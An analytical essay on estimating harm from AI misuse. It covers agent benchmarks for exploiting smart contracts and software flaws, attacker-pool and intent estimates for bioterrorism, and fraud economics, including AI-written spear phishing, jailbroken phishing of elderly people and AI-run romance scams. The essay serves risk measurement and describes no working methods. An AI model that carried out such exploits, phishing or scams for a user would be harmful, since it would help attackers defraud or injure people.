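Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money, have an unusually good verifier. An actor can copy the blockchain, run an attack on the copy and see whether their balance goes up. Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this principle to build a test called SCONE-bench. Each attempt is one agent run of up to an hour, and it succeeds if the agent ends with at least 0.1 more units of the blockchain's currency than it started with.

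They also ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. It made a simulated profit on two.

| GPT-5's search | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total cost of runs | $3,476 |
| Average cost per run | $1.22 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 |
| Average revenue per vulnerable contract | $1,847 |
| Average net profit | $109 |

The success rate was only 0.07%, so a weak verifier would have made the attempts unprofitable. A false-alarm rate of just 1% would have produced about 28 false reports alongside the two real ones, and paying an expert to spend an hour on each would have cost many times the $109. The simulation avoids this cost by rejecting failures without anyone reading them.

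The profit is very uncertain because it rests on two finds. The 95% confidence interval for the cost per vulnerable contract runs from about $480 to $14,000. Xiao and colleagues expect this cost to fall, since they filtered the contracts only crudely and spent most of the money on contracts where the agent found nothing. The flaws were within reach of others, since a real attacker used one of them to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

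Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report newer results in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Mythos Preview had eight tries at each of 12 contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026. It succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million. This shows how much better models have become at exploiting a vulnerable contract, but it can't be used to update the $1,738 figure because the testers had already chosen contracts with a flaw. The result therefore leaves out the cost of searching through thousands of contracts without one.

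### Finding the same flaw again

A verifier can confirm that a flaw is real without showing that it is new. If 1,000 runs each have a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the expected number of finds is ten, but all ten could be the same flaw. Such repeats are common with fuzzers, which are programs that feed vast numbers of generated inputs to software and watch for crashes. In data reproduced by Shape of Code (2023), eight fuzzers ran more than 15,000 times in total on one program and found 77 distinct flaws, many of them repeatedly.

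AI agents also produce duplicate findings. Carlini and colleagues told each agent to focus on a different file so that the agents wouldn't find the same bug hundreds of times. Even so, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its total of reported vulnerabilities fell in November, partly because many reports duplicated its other findings.

A simple model shows why new flaws get harder to find. Suppose one flaw turns up once in 1,000 tries, another once in 2,000, another once in 4,000, and so on. A thousand tries will probably find the easiest one, and each further flaw takes about twice as many tries as the one before, though the easy ones remain easy to find again.

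In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using over four years of processor time. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but finding more bugs in the same time took exponentially more machines for each new bug. They imagine a company that finds nothing new in a month with 25,000 machines, then finds five critical bugs in a month with 2.5 million. Once the company fixes those, an attacker running the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find at most five more in a month.

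The largest numbers are extrapolations. Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times, and their vulnerability data go up to only a few hundred times the original speed. Their law also assumes that the search method stays the same. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg that fuzzers had missed despite extremely heavy testing, so a new model can find flaws that more machines running the old method would almost never reach. Rerunning that model should then bring diminishing returns, though nobody has measured the curve for AI agents as carefully as Böhme and Falk did for fuzzers.

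A thousand people using one model on one program won't find a thousand times as many flaws as one person. They may still do more harm than one person would, since each can use the same easy-to-find flaw against different victims until those victims install a patch. Multiplying attempts by the success rate gives the total number of finds, including duplicates, so an estimate of misuse must also account for how many finds are distinct and how long each stays useful.

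### Defenders can run the same search

Diminishing returns favour whoever searches first, which can be the defender. Once developers have found and fixed the flaws that a model finds easily, an attacker with the same model has to search much harder. Anthropic says that by May 2026, about 50 organisations working with it had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

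Defenders can also sometimes build better verifiers than attackers, because only the owner of a private system can hide a test string in it. That advantage mostly disappears for open-source software, because attackers can set up a copy and plant their own test string in it.

The human bottleneck, however, slows defenders more than attackers. A defender has to confirm each flaw, design a fix that doesn't break anything, and get users to install it. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, and can let a model find out which one that is by trying to exploit each candidate. In an Anthropic test with 50 known Firefox flaws and five tries at each, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 agent runs, compared with two for Opus 4.6. (The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a real attack would be harder.)

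Finding a flaw before attackers do helps defenders only if they also patch it before attackers exploit it. By November, maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them. Some had asked for slower disclosure because they needed more time to design fixes.

### When the check is an experiment

Laboratory biology has nothing like a crash detector. Someone who asks a model for instructions can see at once whether it has refused, but not whether the instructions would work. This is a reason to interpret attack success rates for biological questions carefully, because someone who gets past the safeguards a hundred times may have a hundred plausible answers and no way to rank them.

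The final check is an experiment, which takes money, materials and time. In the earlier example of three-week experiments with a 1% chance of success, one person would need almost six years on average to succeed. If they first screened the instructions with a verifier that has a t of 90% and an f of 30%, they would need 34 experiments on average, or about two years. An expert with the same t but an f of 5% would need six or seven, or about 20 weeks. The instructions are equally good in all three cases, and only the ability to reject bad ones differs.

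Expertise therefore remains valuable even if a model can write a correct protocol. For the same reason, a model could increase the risk by getting better at judging plans without getting better at writing them. An evaluation that measures only how often the model produces a correct answer would miss this improvement.

The experiment is an imperfect verifier too. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice makes a practical mistake four times out of five. Correct instructions will then appear to fail 80% of the time, so t is only 20%. The novice will need five times as many experiments, and each failure is only weak evidence that the instructions were wrong. The laboratory trial mentioned earlier, in which AI made no significant difference to completing the work, is consistent with a large gap between having an answer and being able to use it.

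### The evaluator's own selection

Testers also pick out successes, which is a separate problem from the actor's need to recognise them. Xiao and colleagues report that ten models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts in SCONE-bench, or 51%. Each model tried each contract eight times, and a contract counted as exploited if any of the 80 runs succeeded. The average success rate per run could therefore be anywhere from 0.9%, if all the contracts were equally hard, to 51%, if every run succeeded on the same 207.

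For smart contracts, the pooled figure is still meaningful, because an attacker could make 80 attempts and use the simulation to find the profitable ones. For a task without an easy way to check each attempt, the same figure would greatly exaggerate what an actor could achieve. In both cases, the reader needs to know that the figure is based on up to 80 runs.

Testers make a different error when they try several set-ups, such as different prompts or tools, and report the success rate of the best. Suppose ten set-ups all have a true success rate of 10%, and the tester runs each 50 times. The best of them will score about 17% on average, just by luck. An actor who finds a working attack by luck can keep it, but anyone who adopts the best-scoring set-up should expect a success rate of about 10% on the next 50 runs.

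Testers can avoid the error by using one group of tasks to choose the set-up and another to measure it. Iyengar, for example, uses a small set of trial tasks to decide how to divide a budget between generating and checking, then scores that decision on new tasks.

Selection can make a model look weaker as well. In ExploitGym, a test with 898 known software flaws, the agent tries to retrieve a secret hidden on each target. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets, but its official score is 157 because in the other 69 cases it used a different flaw from the intended one. The stricter count is reasonable for measuring whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but 226 is the better number for estimating misuse because most attackers wouldn't care which flaw let them in.

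## How many people would try

To estimate total harm, we have to multiply a success rate by the number of people who try, and for AI misuse that number is mostly guesswork. Suppose a model has a billion users and one in ten million of them, or 100 people, tries to cause a catastrophe with it each year. The table shows the result if each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and how it changes if the share of users who try is ten times lower or higher.

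| Share of users who try each year | People | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |

A poll of 10,000 users would probably include nobody from this group in any of the three cases, yet the expected harm in the last row is 100 times that in the first. Measured differences between models are often much smaller than that. For example, one of the two versions of Mythos Preview that the UK institute tested completed The Last Ones twice as often as the other.

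### Who belongs in the pool

The relevant people are those who intend to cause harm, have enough skill to do it with the model's help, have access to the model and whatever else they need, and would keep trying after failed attempts. A more capable model lowers the skill required, so it can enlarge this group by adding people who already wanted to cause harm but didn't know how.

AI developers seldom describe these people precisely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic's policy specifies an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no actor. Zhang proposes rating actors on technical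 skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These ratings would help testers decide whether pass@5 or pass@100 suits a given attacker, but they leave out intent, so they can't be used to estimate how many such attackers there are.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, gives a detailed estimate for one narrow threat, that of individuals or groups of up to five trying to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti starts with everyone who could afford the equipment, then estimates how many could make a virus as complex as influenza and get past practical obstacles, including the police. He repeats the estimate for a hypothetical AI that enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps with planning.

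Multiplying his central estimates gives these numbers of able people:

| Group | People | Able now | Able with the AI | Would try, per million a year, now | Would try, with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 66,000 | 730,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 66,000 | 660,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

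The number of able people grows from about 150,000 to 1.4 million with the AI. At the rates in the last two columns, one of them would try about once every 115 years now and once every 15 years with the AI. Righetti's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in the inputs, give median numbers of able people of 89,000 and 981,000.

Part of that increase comes from intent, because Righetti doubles the rate of attempts for the two less skilled groups. He argues elsewhere in the report that people are more likely to try something they expect to work. If the rates stayed the same, the AI would shorten the interval only to 25 years.

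If today's rates also apply to people who lack the skill, two or three people a year would spend at least a month on such a plan, and nearly all of them would fail. With a better model, more of them could succeed even if the number of people who try stayed the same.

### Counting past attempts

Intent is especially hard to estimate. Righetti compares several kinds of evidence, all converted to attempts per million people per year:

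| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Past attempts to get chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | About 0.01 |
| Plots to assassinate US presidents | About 0.1 |
| Number of people with certain extreme beliefs, times how often such people turn violent | 0.00002 to 0.01, as a minimum |
| Survey answers about science graduates | 0.01 to 100, as a maximum |
| Survey answers about laboratory biologists | 1 to 100, as a maximum |

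The highest figure is five million times the lowest. Righetti's 90% intervals for the two more skilled groups run from a tenth of his central estimate to ten times that estimate, so the hundredfold range in the opening example is realistic.

The assassination figure looks wrong. Righetti divides 32 plots by 400 million person-years (one person-year is one person observed for one year), but the United States has accumulated well over 10 billion since 1945. Unless he meant a much narrower group, the rate should be about 0.002 per million person-years. He uses assassination plots only as a rough comparison, but the example shows that a base rate can easily be off by more than a factor of ten.

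Records of attacks also miss many attempts. The Global Terrorism Database, a widely used catalogue, may leave out plots that police foiled or plotters abandoned. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts he interviewed were confident that more than ten people a year had such intentions, over 30 times the rate of public incidents.

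When failed attempts are missing from the record, attackers look more competent than they are. Righetti cites a history of biological crime that lists 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists interested in a biological weapon, eight of whom acquired one. If there were really 30 times as many cases but still only eight acquisitions, the success rate would be 2% instead of 57%. The estimate of today's risk would stay the same, but the estimate of how much AI could add to it would be much higher. A tool that made every attempt succeed would less than double the number of successes if there were 14 cases, but would multiply it by more than 50 if there were 420.

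Some studies use the rate of another crime to estimate how many people would try. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which estimates the harm from a model's biological instructions, uses the 30 mass murders of 2017 as its yearly number of attempts. Righetti thinks attempts to cause an epidemic are probably less than a tenth as common as mass shootings. If so, using the mass murder figure could alone inflate the estimate of harm tenfold.

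Past rates of attack may not last, since terrorism comes in waves. Righetti cites data showing that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A widely reported attack could inspire imitators, although the Covid-19 pandemic doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons.

### Accounts that companies have banned

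AI companies can observe some attackers directly. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the user's intent and skill, the model's capacity to help, and the actual or potential impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

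The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. It leaves out anyone who ran an open model on their own computer. The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people, because one person can open several accounts and a gang can share one.

The rise could also partly reflect which cases investigators found. Suppose they documented 33 riskier accounts and 67 low-risk ones in the first half, then 33 and 26 in the second. The riskier share would rise from 33% to 56% with no increase in riskier accounts. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also saw more requests for help with operations inside networks attackers had already entered, which suggests a real change in behaviour, although better detection could produce that pattern too. They conclude that the number of attackers using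 AI is growing, but a change in shares can't establish that.

### What forecasters expect

There are few biological attacks to count, so researchers often ask experts to estimate the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters in 2025. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities.

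Righetti puts the yearly risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths at 0.15% now and about 1% with the AI described above. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) reviewed his report, and their median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%. These support his figures less than independent estimates would, because the reviewers had seen his reasoning and numbers.

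Knowing the subject may not help much with forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions about a mid-2025 trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. That is some reason to trust superforecasters' predictions about technical skill, but the comparison didn't cover predictions of how many people want to cause an epidemic.

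The forecasters also expected skill to matter less than Righetti's model implies. If a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, they thought a human-caused outbreak would become only twice as likely. In Righetti's scenario, the number of people with the ability grows elevenfold and the risk grows sevenfold. The two scenarios differ, but the forecasters seem to have expected obstacles other than laboratory skill, perhaps including a lack of intent, to limit the risk.

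### The argument that someone will act

If enough people have the means to cause a disaster, someone will use them, even if only a tiny fraction want to. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even if it meant great loss to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". He argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that, for almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it. He thinks the apocalyptic residual is plausibly more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 worldwide.

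Bostrom bases the argument partly on the law of large numbers, but that law doesn't determine the rate. It implies only that the number of such people in a large population will be close to the population times the rate. If the rate is one in a million, the world has about 8,000 such people, but if it is one in a hundred billion, there are probably none.

Bostrom also argues that halving the residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, so he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual lowers it by 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is 10% of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six.

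This reasoning applies when the technology is so easy to use that a large residual could cause many disasters. But when the expected number of successes is well below one, as in Righetti's estimates, halving the number of attackers roughly halves the risk. In a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation. This would reduce the risk much more in Righetti's case than in Bostrom's.

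Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a formula for how long a civilisation is likely to survive when many people could end it. If E people each have a yearly chance P of using a technology that ends civilisation, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median survival time is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. As a proxy for E, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who wrote at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) combines this number with a P of one in a million and gets a median survival time of 3.8 years.

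Both inputs are probably too high. Sotos concedes that far fewer people were engineering organisms. The one-in-a-million chance covers both trying to end civilisation and succeeding, but Righetti's central estimate for expert biologists only trying to cause an epidemic is lower, at 0.3 in a million.

Uncertainty about P raises the estimated chance of survival if everyone shares the same P. Sotos writes that variation in P around its average makes the prospects worse than the formula suggests, but this is true only of differences between people, and the effect is negligible when all the chances are tiny. With 180,000 people and a P of one in a million, the chance of surviving ten years is 17%. If P is equally likely to be zero or two in a million for everyone, its average is the same, but the chance of surviving ten years is 51%. The argument therefore needs good evidence of a minimum rate,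 which an average of several guesses can't provide.

No lone attacker is known to have caused an epidemic, but by the rule of three, 30 years without one rules out only a yearly risk above about 10%. The historical record is therefore consistent with both Righetti's estimate of 0.15% and much higher ones.

Well-meaning people can produce a similar result. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who each decide independently whether to do something risky, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. In one of their examples, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, so with four people there is about a 50% chance that at least one goes ahead.

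*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out that this result depends on people not being fully rational, because a rational person would take into account that acting alone means everyone else has judged the action harmful. The curse applies to people who are trying to serve the common good, not to malicious people. It still matters for the size of the pool, because one well-meaning person who publishes a dangerous method could give many others the means to use it.

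### Whether able people would choose such an attack

People who argue that someone will act often apply the same rate of intent to everyone with the means. Several of Righetti's interviewees thought that intent rises with skill, because people who work with viruses are more aware of the option and people who expect to succeed have more reason to try. He therefore gives laboratory biologists ten times the rate of other science graduates. But terrorists tend to be younger and less wealthy than average, and studies have found that many lone attackers are incompetent. If people with the intent are less likely than others to have the means, multiplying the share of people with the intent by the share with the means will overestimate how many people have both.

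The relationship also affects what defenders can do. Bostrom notes that laboratories can screen the few people who have access to a technology while it requires specialist skills and equipment. Screening becomes much less useful once an average person can use the technology.

Would-be attackers also have to prefer the new method to familiar ones. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, and lone attackers usually choose simple plots. Even al-Qaeda's leaders were at first sceptical of the September 11 plan because of its scale and complexity. An infectious disease could also kill an attacker's own supporters, which may be why al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person.

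They went ahead anyway, so a lack of precedent is limited protection. Righetti also reports the view that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo might have pursued viruses if it had had access to modern biology. The cult tried to make biological weapons, but it failed several times and turned to the nerve gas sarin. Righetti expects most attackers to give up too, with only about 8% of those who spend a month on a plan continuing for a year.

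These considerations matter less for ordinary cybercrime, where attackers already use AI for familiar methods and far more people intend to attack because they can profit.

### When a few skilled actors cause most of the harm

The number of attackers can be a poor guide to harm when attackers differ greatly in skill. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that cyber risk often comes from a few highly capable actors, and that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. Suppose the 10 most skilled of 1,000 attackers cause 90% of the damage. A model that doubled the number of unskilled attackers would increase total damage by about 10%, while one that made the 10 experts twice as effective would increase it by 90%.

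Even if a few attacks cause most of the harm, the most skilled people don't necessarily carry them out. An attacker of ordinary ability might happen to find a badly protected hospital. In Anthropic's data, technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation). The highest-scoring account had used 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue, fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because its software let Claude carry out long stretches of a spying operation by itself.

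This is limited evidence against Linder and colleagues, because the score combines several signs of risk and doesn't measure damage. Claude also judged users' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and the most skilled attackers may be best at avoiding detection. Building the software that ran the spying operation presumably took considerable skill.

Better models could make expertise less important. Righetti estimates that people with doctorates in laboratory biology make up 13% of the people able to carry out an attack today, but account for about 70% of that group's expected attempts. With the hypothetical AI, twice as many of these biologists would be able to carry out an attack, but they would make up only 3% of the able group and account for less than 20% of its expected attempts.

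## What fraud shows about cheap attempts

There have been almost no catastrophic attacks to study, but fraud is common. Fraudsters make enormous numbers of nearly free attempts, almost all of which fail, and victims report some of the successes to the police. Fraud is therefore the best available test of whether multiplying the number of attempts by a success rate gives a good estimate of harm.

### A spam campaign measured from the inside

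People mostly guessed at the success rate of spam until Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured it in *Spamalytics*. They studied Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam. Storm's computers received their instructions through intermediary machines, so the researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and replaced the links in the spam that passed through. Anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. Storm would have sent the emails anyway, so the study added no spam.

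The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy for 26 days. An attempt here is one email.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one purchase for every 12 million emails. The copied site showed an error at the checkout, so Kanich and colleagues assumed that everyone who reached it would have paid. The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88. The eight intermediaries handled about 1.5% of Storm's computers, so the whole network may have taken in about $7,000 a day. If it had sent spam continuously, it may have taken in $3.5 million a year. Press reports had quoted an IBM researcher as saying that Storm's spam made "millions and millions of dollars every day".

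Even if the campaign was typical, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly figure is wide, from about $2.3 million to $5 million, because there were only 28 purchases. The campaign may not have been typical, and Kanich and colleagues warn against using their rates in other contexts. Two other Storm campaigns tried to get people to run a program and succeeded with one email in 265,000 and one in 178,000, roughly 50 and 70 times the pharmacy campaign's rate.

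The pharmacy campaign would have lost money at the going price for sending spam, just under $80 per million emails. Sending the emails would have cost nearly $1,000 per purchase, about 20 times the seller's commission of about $50 on a typical $100 purchase. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves and so didn't have to pay anyone to send the spam.

### Why scammers send implausible messages

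Many scams begin with an easy step and continue with a laborious one. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, analyses emails that promise the recipient a share of a fortune. Each email costs almost nothing to send, but the scammer then has to correspond at length with anyone who replies. Most of these people eventually back out, which wastes the scammer's effort.

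Let V be the amount a victim sends, C the cost of a conversation, and p the chance that someone who replies will pay. Pursuing a reply is profitable on average if pV is greater than C, or:

p > C / V

(Herley writes the threshold as C/(G + C) because his G is the gain minus the cost of the conversation.) If a victim sends $2,000 and a conversation costs $20, the scammer breaks even when 1% of those who reply pay. If a conversation costs $0.20, the scammer breaks even when 0.01% pay, or one in 10,000.

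The wording of the first email affects who replies. Suppose a plausible email draws 10,000 replies and an implausible one draws 500, mostly from very gullible people.

| | Plausible email | Implausible email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 10,000 | 500 |
| People who pay $2,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 20 (4%) |
| Result at $20 per conversation | $100,000 loss | $30,000 profit |
| Result at $0.20 per conversation | $98,000 profit | $39,900 profit |

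At $20, the scammer does better with the implausible email because it puts off people who would have wasted the scammer's time. This would explain why 51% of the emails on a site that catalogues such scams named Nigeria as the source of the money, even though many people associate the country with this fraud. But Herley infers the motive from the wording and has no data on scammers' costs. Some may simply copy other scammers' emails.

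At $0.20 per conversation, the plausible email is more profitable. If a model can conduct the conversation that cheaply, scammers have a reason to write more believable messages and pursue people who are less likely to pay. The model doesn't need to be as persuasive as a person. If only 25 of the 10,000 people paid, the profit would be $48,000, compared with $30,000 for a human scammer using the implausible email.

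Cheap conversations also make it easier for a scammer to survive a run of failures. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer has $10,000, pays $20 per target and succeeds with one target in 1,000. The scammer has a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. At $0.20 per target, the same budget covers 50,000 targets, which yield about 50 successes.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested whether a model could do this work in romance-baiting, a scam that builds an online relationship before taking the victim's money. Gangs use trafficked or coerced workers who each manage dozens of conversations at once. In an experiment, participants chatted with a human and an AI without knowing that one partner was an AI, and they trusted the AI more. The AI also got 46% of them to do a task it requested, compared with 18% for the human. Doing a task for a chat partner is a much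 smaller step than handing over one's savings, but the result suggests that scammers may be able to save on labour without becoming less persuasive.

### Where all the attacks go

Most people take few precautions online, yet most escape serious harm each year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by the fact that large-scale attacks must make a profit on average. An attacker who knows a dog's name may occasionally be able to get into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the attacker could take from the accounts those names opened.

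An attack that works in a test may never be worth trying on most people, and even a successful attack may not make any money. This is the strongest objection to multiplying attempts by a success rate.

Part of the difficulty is finding suitable victims. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) distinguishes attacks that take little more effort when the number of targets doubles, such as spam, from those that take effort for each target. Attackers of the second kind have to choose whom to attack, which is harder when there are fewer suitable victims.

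The 2012 paper shows how strong this limit can be. Suppose one person in 100,000 is a profitable target, each such target yields $2,000, and each attack costs $20. The attacker scores everyone, and a random profitable target outscores a random unprofitable one 95% of the time. The most profitable strategy still reaches only about 3.5% of the profitable targets, or about 70 of the 2,000 in a population of 200 million. Reaching more of them would cost more than it earned, because too many attacks would fail.

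Thieves also have to turn access into cash. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that emptying an American's bank account takes much more than a password, because banks can reverse fraudulent transfers. The thief therefore needs a "money mule", someone who receives the transfer and forwards the money in a way that can't be reversed. In their example, a thief moves $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes the $9,000 back from the mule, so the mule loses $8,100 and the account holder loses nothing.

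Most mules handle only one transfer, so thieves constantly need new ones. Florêncio and Herley cite a Cisco estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every one that mules have the capacity to use. With that surplus, doubling the number of stolen passwords would add almost nothing to the amount stolen. Multiplying attempts by the success rate still works if "success" means receiving the money, but that rate halves when attempts double. Applying the rate measured at today's volume to a much larger volume will therefore overestimate the harm.

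Competition has a similar effect. If more thieves pursue the same pool of money, each gets less, and frequent thefts lead banks and software companies to improve their defences.

### How AI could loosen the limits

The number of victims an attacker can profitably reach depends heavily on the cost per target. If that cost falls from $20 to $0.20 in the example above, the most profitable strategy reaches about 57% of the profitable targets instead of 3.5%, or roughly 1,100 people instead of 70. It also attacks about three million unprofitable targets instead of 3,600. The calculation leaves out competition and better defences, but it shows that a technology can greatly increase the number of victims without making anyone more gullible.

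Herley's 2016 paper put spear phishing, which uses deceptive messages tailored to the recipient, among the attacks that don't scale, because someone has to research each target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) automated that research in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Their tool searched the web for information about each person and used it to write an email. They randomly assigned 101 participants to four groups and counted how many people clicked a link:

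| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with human help | 56% |

In an earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked a link in emails written by a GPT model, while 69% to 79% did so in emails designed by hand using expert rules. AI had apparently caught up by 2024, but each group in the later experiment had only about 25 people. With groups that small, the 95% confidence interval for a 54% click rate runs from about 33% to 74%, so either the experts or the AI could have been much better. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person.

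A click rate from an experiment like this can't be multiplied by the number of emails criminals send to estimate how many people would click. Even the ordinary phishing email had a click rate about 4,000 times Storm's rate of visits per email. Heiding and colleagues had adjusted that email until the email programs they tested accepted it, whereas mail servers rejected most of Storm's emails. Their participants had also signed up to receive marketing emails and supplied their affiliation and field of work. Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI could make phishing large audiences up to 50 times as profitable, but they base this on an economic model, not data on criminals' earnings.

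*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a test of AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California, some of whom clicked. This extends the evidence beyond universities, though these volunteers had also agreed to join a study about emails.

It is less clear whether AI makes cashing out easier. Writing better emails doesn't in itself create more money mules, but thieves recruit mules by deceiving them, often with a fake job offer, and a persuasive model could help with that. Scammers can also avoid needing a mule by persuading victims to send the money themselves in cryptocurrency, which is hard to recover. According to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), reported losses from fraud involving cryptocurrency rose from $9.2 billion in 2024 to $11.3 billion in 2025. Cryptocurrency would have made the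 need for mules less of a limit even without AI, but it also makes persuasion more useful to scammers, and models reduce the effort persuasion takes.

Scammers can also find victims by approaching people who have already lost money. Herley suggested in 2012 that such people might be more likely to fall for an offer to recover the money. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion.

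### What the loss figures can attribute to AI

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. That was 26% more than in 2024. The FBI's report had a section on AI for the first time. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts the AI-related total at 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that AI-related investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams overall.

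The AI figures come from complaints that mention AI, so they miss victims who never realised that a model had written to them. The FBI acknowledges that the true numbers could be higher. But some of the scams in the total would have worked just as well without AI. The $893 million could therefore underestimate fraud involving AI and still overestimate uplift, the losses that AI added.

Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if none of the $893 million would have been lost without AI, that sum would explain only about a fifth of the increase. Undetected use of AI, cryptocurrency, or a greater willingness to report fraud could account for some of the rest, but these causes can't be separated using the totals alone.

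The figures suggest that the limits on fraud are weaker than they once were. In a 2016 paper, Herley cited an estimate that the world's spammers together earned only tens of millions of dollars a year, and argued that cybercriminals had much less money to share than people assumed. Victims' losses aren't the same as criminals' income, and spam is only one kind of cybercrime, but losses of $20.9 billion in one country are hard to reconcile with criminals earning so little in total.

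### Why fraud may not predict catastrophic attacks

The need to make a profit restrains fraudsters but not someone who wants to kill people. Such an attacker does not need to cash out stolen money and may accept a large financial loss. Herley limits his argument to attackers who want money and notes that the profit constraint disappears if an attacker places infinite value on success. Attackers with other motives still have limited budgets, but evidence from fraud could lead us to underestimate how long they would persist.

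Estimates based on fraud could also overstate how well attackers would learn while attempting a catastrophic attack. A scammer can send two versions of an email to a million people each and soon see which brings in more money. Most visits to the copied pharmacy site came within a day of the email. A payment confirms that the scam worked, much as a crash confirms some software flaws. Someone trying to cause an epidemic might wait weeks for an ambiguous result and have the resources for only a few attempts.

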